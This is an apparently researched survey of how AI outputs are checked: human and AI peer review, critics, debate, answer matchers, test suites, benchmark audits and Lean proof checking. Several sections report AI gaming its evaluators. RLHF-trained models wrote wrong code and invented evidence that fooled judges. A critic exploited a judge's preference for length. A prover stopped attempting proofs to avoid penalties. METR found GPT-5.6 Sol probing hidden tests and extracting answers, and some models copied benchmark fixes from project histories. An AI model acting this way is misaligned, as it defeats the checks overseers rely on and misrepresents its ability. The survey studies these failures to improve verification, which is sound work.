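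Expert committees disagree too. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If both had chosen that many at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of the papers, so review removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

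Reviewers also notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and pairs of human reviewers overlapped on 3.4% of their points. This helps editors, because two reviewers give them nearly twice as many different points as one. It also means that when one reviewer doesn't mention a flaw, that is weak evidence that the flaw isn't there.

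### What an expert sees

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, allowing six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. David Africa, an author of the original study, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it tested, and that one of its measures might be circular. The other paper was about detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called that conclusion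 "a huge leap".

Language-model reviewers had already raised many of these objections, including the hand-picked traits. But they listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The authors' expertise mattered most in deciding which of the known flaws were fatal.

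The agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. This doesn't show that the model can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. The human graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way.

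### Wrong answers that persuade

The Wen experiment tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to mislead its judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to imitate those ratings, and train the generator to score well with the reward model. Wen and colleagues trained two small models of the time this way. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs, and its reward came from the crude check with the two easiest tests, which stood in for a human rater.

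People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers and calculated the false positive rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | FPR before | FPR after | Highest possible TPR/FPR, before and after |
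|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 and 1.5 |
| Passages, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 and 1.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 and 2.1 |

The last column assumes that the judges accept every right answer. Even on that assumption, their approval of a program would at best double the odds that it is right, whereas earlier it could have more than tripled them. The approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, but the share of right answers barely changed.

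The trained programmer model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. The judges wrote tests instead, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. One of these programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%. On the passages, the trained model invented more believable evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument.

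The passage results reflect the time limit as much as the training. A typical passage had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Liu and colleagues discarded any participant who read faster than 400 words a minute, and at that speed a passage would take more than nine minutes. Judges had only three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The programming result is harder to dismiss, because the judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, wrote slightly more tests, and still made more mistakes. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have taught the model to mislead.

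These models were small and are now old. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The models moved opinions 8.2 points further on a 100-point scale than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations to a children's charity.

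The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how fast. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply, while the models wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. This suggests that judges should worry about a generator that can produce more plausible detail than they can check. The experiment can't show how often people would accept a false claim, because policy proposals have no answer key.

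Rhetorical tricks can sway judges even when an opponent can answer back. Liu and colleagues had language models argue over who committed the crime in short detective stories, one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon, length or a logical fallacy. Among 369 judges, this moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. Such tricks may have a smaller effect in general, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six language models. They also couldn't establish an effect for any of the four tricks separately.

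### Written critiques

A second model, the critic, can help a judge by describing any mistakes it finds in the generator's answer. The judge reads both the answer and the critique before deciding. In the earlier counting problem, a careless solver gets 53 by counting some numbers twice, and a judge who reads a tidy solution may miss the error. If the critic points out that the solution counts 30 twice, the judge only has to check that 30 is a multiple of both 3 and 5.

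This relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A simple model shows how much depends on it. Let c be the chance that the critic points out a real flaw in a wrong answer, and v the chance that the judge then confirms it. Let h be the chance that the critic alleges a flaw in a right answer, and w the chance that the judge wrongly believes it. If the judge otherwise decides as before, then

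new FPR = FPR × (1 − c·v)

new TPR = TPR × (1 − h·w).

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers (the TPR) and 48% of wrong ones (the FPR, roughly the rate for the trained programs in the Wen experiment). A critic finds a real flaw in 60% of wrong answers and reports a false flaw in 30% of right answers. If the judge confirms 80% of the real flaws and believes 20% of the false ones, the FPR falls to 25% and the TPR only to 85%. The ratio TPR/FPR rises from 1.9 to 3.4.

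If the judge can't check the critic's claims and believes half of the true ones and half of the false ones, the ratio rises only to 2.3. All of this gain comes from the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so if the critic objected to both equally often, its critiques wouldn't help this judge at all.

In early experiments, Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave people model-written critiques of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) used an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to do the same for code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critiques helped people find flaws, but that the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce answers that are harder to criticise, so a stronger critic may bring no net gain if the generator improves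 at the same pace.

Elasky and colleagues tested when a critique helps. They used weaker language models as judges, so their results apply to people only by analogy. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. They compared this with consultancy, where the judge gets only the model's defence of its own answer. They scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

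The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The 7-point gain came with simpler instructions, and the same pair gained 14 points with the main ones. In the three successful pairs, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points and its false negative rate hardly changed. Useful critiques typically contained something concrete, such as an input on which the program failed. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

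In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solution much less often once they had a critic's comments, which they treated as testimony to summarise. In the model above, v and w had moved closer together. The two problems always occurred together, so five pairs can't show which mattered more.

In the study of Nature-family papers, experts judged 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers had raised to be correct. An author or editor would still have to recognise the wrong ones, nearly one in five. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that in trials of a Google reviewing tool at two conferences, 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took them more than an hour to fix. These authors were better placed than other readers to confirm a flaw, because they knew their own proofs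 and had good reason to repair them.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey taken after a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI conference. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents considered the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 49.4% thought it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

### Debate between two models

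A critic may have little incentive to search hard for errors, or may agree with a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 to provide that incentive. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, read each other's arguments and reply over several rounds. A human judge picks the winner, which receives the reward in training. Irving and colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

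Much of debate's early success came from letting debaters see evidence that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a passage hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the judges' accuracy further. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters had helped partly by finding the right quotations. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and it did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

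The newest test with people gives debate some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, one true and one false. Participants picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy version, where one model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

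The final 57.6% is low, since guessing between two options would give 50%. The gain is large partly because the judges started below 50%, as many held a mistaken general belief that made the false statement attractive. On related questions that the debate had not covered, the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant, so it doesn't support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carried over.

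Language models gained less consistently in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. These judges already knew much more than the human participants, so they had less to learn from an argument and more chances to be misled by it.

A debater can learn to exploit the judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

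The solver reached at best 74.7% accuracy when it trained with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the answer key. With the critic, the judge could also still tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer.

This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques kept getting longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that people were much less swayed by an AI that had to write at human length. But as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

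The researchers also tried using the answer key to reward the critic when it persuaded the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change. A critic that correctly identifies a flaw may still fail to convince a weak judge.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. In the original recursive form of debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller subclaims, the opponent challenges one of them, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge. A dishonest debater can abuse this by splitting an easy question into hard subclaims. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, but neither side can tell which. An opponent who challenges a step at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing the false one, so the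 judge will almost always find the challenged step sound and side with the dishonest debater. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It breaks the assumption behind critiques, because the opponent can't point to a specific flaw for the judge to confirm.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and asserts that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the example, Bob could give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps were independent, the whole argument would have only a 37% chance of being sound. Bob would have expressed serious doubt about the conclusion without locating the error,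 and Alice couldn't easily show that any one of his estimates was far off.

The same arithmetic is a problem for honest provers, because a sound argument with 1,000 steps would also end up at 37% if Bob were slightly unsure of each step. The method therefore needs stability, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument, but an honest prover may be unable to establish a correct one. The protocol then produces false negatives rather than false positives.

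Theorists have since studied the limits of such protocols. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that a judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate transcript to reach the right decision, even on complex problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that their protocol is the best possible among those that use human judgements but no information about how people reach them.

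Results like these are only as good as the human judgements they depend on. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, weighted voting helped human judges most, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less reliable. When judges with similar backgrounds deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. The opposite happened in diverse groups.

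### Answers written to be checked

Developers can train the generator to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding a critic. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used a prover-verifier game, in which a generator learns to write solutions that a small, weak verifier can evaluate. The training runs in rounds and is adversarial, so the verifier also has to handle attempts to fool it. Elasky and colleagues note that the method is meant to produce clear reasoning, not directly to produce true conclusions. A clear solution may still be wrong, but its mistakes should be easier to find.

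Before training, the model in the Wen experiment divided its code into small named functions, so human judges could often see which one contained the mistake. Training did not reward readability, and the model's programs became so tangled that judges had to fall back on tests too simple to expose the errors.

To check a research result by repeating the experiment, a reviewer needs the code, the random seeds that fix its chance elements, and a record of what was run, as well as clear prose. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

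## Answer keys and software tests

In most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers. For mathematics, it is usually an answer matcher, which compares the model's final answer with an answer key. Matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. For software, it is a test suite, which runs the model's program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Test suites err mostly by accepting incorrect programs.

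### From a written solution to a verdict

A matcher has to find the final answer before it can compare it with anything, so developers usually tell the model to put its answer in a marked box. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure:

1. The program extracts the answer that follows the model's reasoning.
2. Math-Verify, an open-source library, parses the answer and rewrites it as a standard string of characters.
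3. If the string is identical to the key, the program accepts the answer.
4. If not, Math-Verify checks whether the two expressions are mathematically equal.

If the key is 1/2 and the model answers 0.5, the strings differ, but the fourth step should find that the numbers are equal. If the key is the interval (−∞, −5) and the model answers k < −5, both describe all the numbers below −5, but a program that has no rule for turning inequalities into intervals will reject the answer. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as an example of a right answer that a matcher can reject for its form.

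A matcher's errors are mostly correct answers that it rejects. It accepts an answer only if it equals the key in a way that somebody has programmed it to check, so it rejects correct answers written in other forms. It seldom accepts a wrong answer, because wrong answers rarely happen to equal the key.

### How often matchers reject right answers

Xu and colleagues had a small reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. A widely used matcher, Prime Verifier, rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required box. Two language models then re-marked the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers checked 200 of these 87,000 by hand and found only one mistake.

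The paper's abstract gives this figure as a share of all the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. The false negative rate must be much lower. The model gave about a million answers, and if nearly all of those outside the 226,000 were right and accepted, the matcher rejected around 10% of right answers. A strict examiner might also reject some of the 87,000, such as 85.71 where the key is 600/7, or 1.3% where it is 1.27%.

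Other measurements are close to that 10%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based matchers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, and that at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers, probably because more of those answers contain words, which Xu and colleagues found to be the most common cause of wrongful rejections.

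When answer-matching programs reject correct answers, the cause is often formatting rather than mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was an error. Four configurations of common matchers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest figures came from two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and those settings disagreed on half of the rewrites. With the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, including the rejection of a correctly typeset 1/2 because a full stop followed it.

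These percentages are not false negative rates for real use, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. A model that never ends its answer with a full stop, for example, would never be marked wrong for one. Xin also scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle, so the four figures cover slightly different inputs. The figures still show how much a benchmark score can depend on a setting that papers seldom report. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the method of extracting the answer shifted scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points, more than the gap between many competing models.

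One of the four configurations also accepted wrong answers. It allowed numbers to differ by one part in 10,000, which is sensible for rounded decimals but not for exact whole numbers. It accepted every answer that was off by one if the key was 10,000 or more, and none if the key was smaller. Its overall acceptance rate for these answers, 16%, doesn't show this threshold.

Developers can easily miss faults like these if they test a matcher mainly by giving it the key as the answer. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, a 2026 paper, reports that its matcher accepted 247 of 248 test inputs, but 201 were the keys themselves. The other 47 were rewrites, and the one it rejected differed from the key only in how it wrote the fraction 25/2.

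A common fix is to have a language model recheck the answers that the matcher rejects. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to do this. It can correct false negatives, but because it reviews only rejections, it can't remove false positives, and it may add some. Gupta and Joshi point out that the TinyV paper doesn't report how often the model adds them.

### How a wrong program passes

Suppose a developer wants a program that counts the whole numbers from 1 to n that are divisible by 3 or by 5. A faulty program divides n by 3 and by 5, rounds both results down and adds them. For n = 10 it returns 3 + 2 = 5, which is correct. It is correct for every n up to 14, because 15 is the first number divisible by both and so the first to be counted twice. The program therefore passes a test suite that contains only 5, 10 and 12. It would fail a test with n = 100, where it returns 53 instead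 of 47.

A test suite can accept a faulty program, because it catches an error only if someone has thought of an input that triggers it. This is why the larger HumanEval+ suite caught so many programs that had passed the original tests. Software that compares answers with a key can make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer that it fails to match.

Adding tests to a suite doesn't guarantee correct results, though. Gupta and Joshi describe the same exercise for MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong, and the extended suite had rejected the rest incorrectly.

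Tests for large programs have gaps too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, in which a model receives a problem report and must fix the project's code. In an audit by Shreshth Rajan, cited by Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker searched for known-wrong changes that would pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried, and for 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures measure how often an attacker could find a gap, so they are weak evidence of how often an accidental error passes the tests.

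Having a model write more tests to catch incorrect repairs can cause correct ones to be rejected. In the same audit, 61.9% of the model-written tests meant to close the gaps were defective and rejected the project's own correct repair.

Careful work can keep both error rates low. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a verifier for scientific computing tasks that accepted 2 of 100 invalid results and rejected 2 of 100 valid ones. People who didn't know the verifier's verdicts judged which results were valid. With samples this small, either true error rate could be as high as about 7%. The errors involved numerical tolerances and geometrically equivalent shapes, the same kind of difficulty that matchers have.

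### When the key or the test is wrong

If the answer key is wrong on a problem, even a perfect matcher rejects every right answer and accepts only answers that repeat the key's mistake. Recent audits of three leading benchmarks found that faulty problems are common.

| Benchmark | Faulty problems | Share of those reviewed | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 147 | 42% of 350 | 42% |
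| SWE-bench Verified | 82 | 59.4% of 138 | at least 16.4% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents with a researcher | 200 | 70% of 286 | 27.4% of 731 |
| SWE-bench Pro, software engineers | 249 | 87% of 286 | 34.1% of 731 |

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the research organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, which together made up 42% of the collection. A month earlier, Epoch AI had announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog doesn't separate wrong answer keys from faults in the questions, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of wrong keys.

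The answer format was probably not to blame. A model submits its FrontierMath answer as a short Python function that returns a number or another mathematical object, which avoids most problems with full stops and typesetting. But this doesn't correct a wrong answer key, and few people can spot one on problems this hard.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the task description. For example, one task was to write a tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function called get_annotation. The description didn't include that name, so a correct program that used a different one would fail. In another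 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out.

These faults produce false negatives, the opposite of the usual error for tests. One reason is that the projects' developers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, rather than every repair that would work. The other is that OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, where tests that are too strict would show up. Tests that are too lenient would be more common among the problems that o3 solved easily, which the audit left out.

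If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve and all the others were sound, the highest possible score on the full benchmark would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Some models had also passed faulty tests because they had memorized the original fixes. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for.

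OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed them, and so did a separate group of engineers. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, which may contain further faults. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose lenient tests as the main fault, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The agents may therefore be better at explaining why a good program failed than at noticing that a bad one passed.

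The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks, which is suspiciously high. About 23% to 25% of the tasks, not counting those with lenient tests, were broken in ways that should make a correct solution fail, so an honest solver would score no more than about 77%. Either the models guessed some of the unstated requirements, or they found the answers elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* supports the second explanation. It reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

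### Eleven hours or 270

If a model cheats on a test, its score depends on how the evaluator counts the cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, to get a better result without solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

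METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

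None of the three methods measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for defeating the test. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

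### What matchers and tests leave out

A matcher checks only the final answer, so it can't detect flawed reasoning that leads to a correct one. In the counting problem with numbers up to 100, a solver might find 34 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, both wrong, then add them, subtract the six multiples of both, and still reach the correct answer of 47. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) acknowledges that its own answer checks don't assess the reasoning. The experts in the Rao study often found such flaws in accepted solutions. A better key wouldn't catch these flaws, because the final answers are already right.

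The same gap appears when a task asks for a general rule but the checker tests only the results. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to find a rule for sorting examples into groups. Some models instead listed the group for each example, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The lists passed, although they would be useless for new examples.

Tests of a program's output also don't check how the program is written. A program could answer the counting question from a stored table of a thousand results and pass every test up to n = 1,000. An engineer who later needed to count multiples of 7 instead of 5 would have to start again. More tests of the same kind would not reveal that the code is hard to read or change, so a developer who cares about maintenance still needs a reviewer.

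Tests can cover speed, security and unusual inputs, but only if somebody thinks to include them. A suite for the counting program might never try zero, a negative number or a value so large that the program runs for hours, so the program could pass every test and still fail in those cases.

An answer key also requires somebody to know the answer already. Nobody knows the answers to the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI announced in September 2026, so Epoch instead uses a program that checks proofs written in Lean.

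## How Lean checks a proof and what can be put to it

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, together with the program that checks them. Formalising a statement or proof means writing it in a language like Lean. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), most Lean proofs build on mathlib, a shared library of hundreds of thousands of theorems.

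### A theorem in three lines

In the counting problem, the careless solver counted 15, 30 and 45 twice because every multiple of 15 is also a multiple of 3 and of 5. Here is a Lean proof of the part about 3:

```
theorem three_divides (n : Nat) (h : 15 ∣ n) : 3 ∣ n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨5 * k, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces a whole number n and an assumption, h, that 15 divides n. The conclusion, that 3 divides n, follows the last single colon. The other two lines are the proof. Since 15 divides n, n is 15 times some number, and the second line names that number k and the equation hk. The third line gives 5k as the number that equals n when multiplied by 3. It uses omega, a built-in procedure for simple equations and inequalities between whole numbers, to do the arithmetic.

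Programming languages sort data into types. For example, 47 is a term of the type Nat, the whole numbers from zero up. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. "3 divides n" means that n = 3c for some number c, so a term of this type consists of a number c and a proof that n = 3c. A proof that 3 divides every n divisible by 15 is a function that takes any n, along with a proof that 15 divides it, and returns a proof that 3 divides it. A false statement is a type with no terms, so it has no proof.

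Writing the full term by hand would be tedious for any proof longer than this one. The commands `obtain`, `exact` and `omega` are tactics, small programs that build the term piece by piece. After each tactic, Lean can show the author which goals remain.

If the author writes 6 * k instead of 5 * k, omega has to prove that n = 18k from n = 15k, which doesn't follow unless k is zero. The tactic fails, and Lean reports an error there and doesn't accept the theorem. An author who is stuck can write "sorry" in place of the missing argument. Lean then processes the rest of the file, but it gives a warning and records that the theorem depends on an unproved claim. Anyone using Lean as a verifier has to reject such proofs.

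### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the proof

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, does the final check. It takes the finished term and works out its type from the inside outwards by fixed rules. Under the rule for using a theorem, if f turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a is a proof of A, then f applied to a is a proof of B. If a proves something else, the kernel rejects the term. Finally, the kernel compares the type of the whole term with the statement of the theorem being proved.

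The tactics can therefore contain mistakes. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, started a long discussion among Lean users about how far to trust such proofs. In the discussion, Niels Voss explained that the part of Lean that runs the tactics has bugs and may let an incorrect proof through, but the kernel should then catch it. If a fault in omega produced a bad argument for n = 18k, the kernel would still reject the theorem. The kernel's check also makes it safe to let a language model write the proof.

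The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a beginner or a model wrote the proof, and the length and confident tone that sway human judges don't affect the result. Anyone with the file can repeat the check. A proof may depend on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms and can list the ones any theorem depends on, so a reader can see whether the author has added another.

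Rute started the discussion because amateurs and AI systems had begun to offer Lean proofs of open problems, and he thought the community had no clear standard for judging them. The kernel has had occasional bugs, and someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims.

### Selecting and training with Lean

For formal statements, Lean comes close to an oracle verifier, so generating more attempts keeps raising the chance of getting a proof that is known to be correct. If a model proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has a 92% chance of producing at least one proof in 25,600 attempts, and Lean will identify any proof it produces. Tan reports that Goedel-Prover, an open model from 2025, made up to 25,600 attempts on its hardest problems.

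Lean can also guide the search before a proof is complete. A program can try several tactics at one point in the proof, keep those that Lean accepts, and go back when an approach fails. DeepSeek-Prover, another open model, works this way. Its second version first splits a hard theorem into smaller ones.

In training, a proof receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. The model tries to prove a large set of formal statements, and the developer trains it on the proofs that Lean accepts. The improved model can then prove some of the harder statements, and those proofs are used in the next round of training. According to Tan, both DeepSeek-Prover and AlphaProof work this way. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that the company described in *Nature* in 2025. Together with a separate system for geometry, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical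 Olympiad.

The later Goedel-Prover used smaller models than DeepSeek-Prover but scored nearly eight percentage points higher on standard benchmarks. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of university-level problems. These scores are hard to compare without knowing how much computation each system used, since a system allowed 25,600 attempts at a problem has far more chances to solve it than a system allowed one. By September 2026, general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI were producing the largest Lean proofs.

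A model that receives a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise learns nothing from a theorem it never proves. Many training methods compare a group of attempts at the same theorem and reinforce those that scored above average, but if every attempt scores zero, none is above average. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, gave partial credit each time Lean confirmed that a step had reduced the number of remaining goals. In one algebra problem, the number fell from three to zero during the proof. With partial credit, a model with four billion parameters reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 without it.

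Both versions of this model ended up solving essentially all the problems, so the partial credit sped up training but did not improve the final model. The speed-up was also modest. A single run in an early pilot suggested a speed-up of 2.4 times, but the advantage reversed when the researchers repeated the run, so they based their claim on five runs of each version.

Lean's verdicts can be correct and still make a bad training reward. In another experiment, Li and Shi penalised the model for each step that Lean rejected and gave it no reward for finishing. The success rate collapsed in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors was to stop attempting proofs.

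### Getting a claim into Lean

Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to write the statement in Lean's language, and every concept in it needs a definition. Mathlib doesn't have all of these definitions. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of open problems, needed over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean code that mathlib lacked. Another participant was adding missing material on planar graphs, networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing. Planar graphs are a standard university topic, so mathlib's gaps in late 2025 extended beyond obscure fields.

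Formalising a single definition in advanced mathematics can take a lot of work. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a recent result by Peter Scholze, a team of experts needed a month to translate just the statement of the key theorem into Lean.

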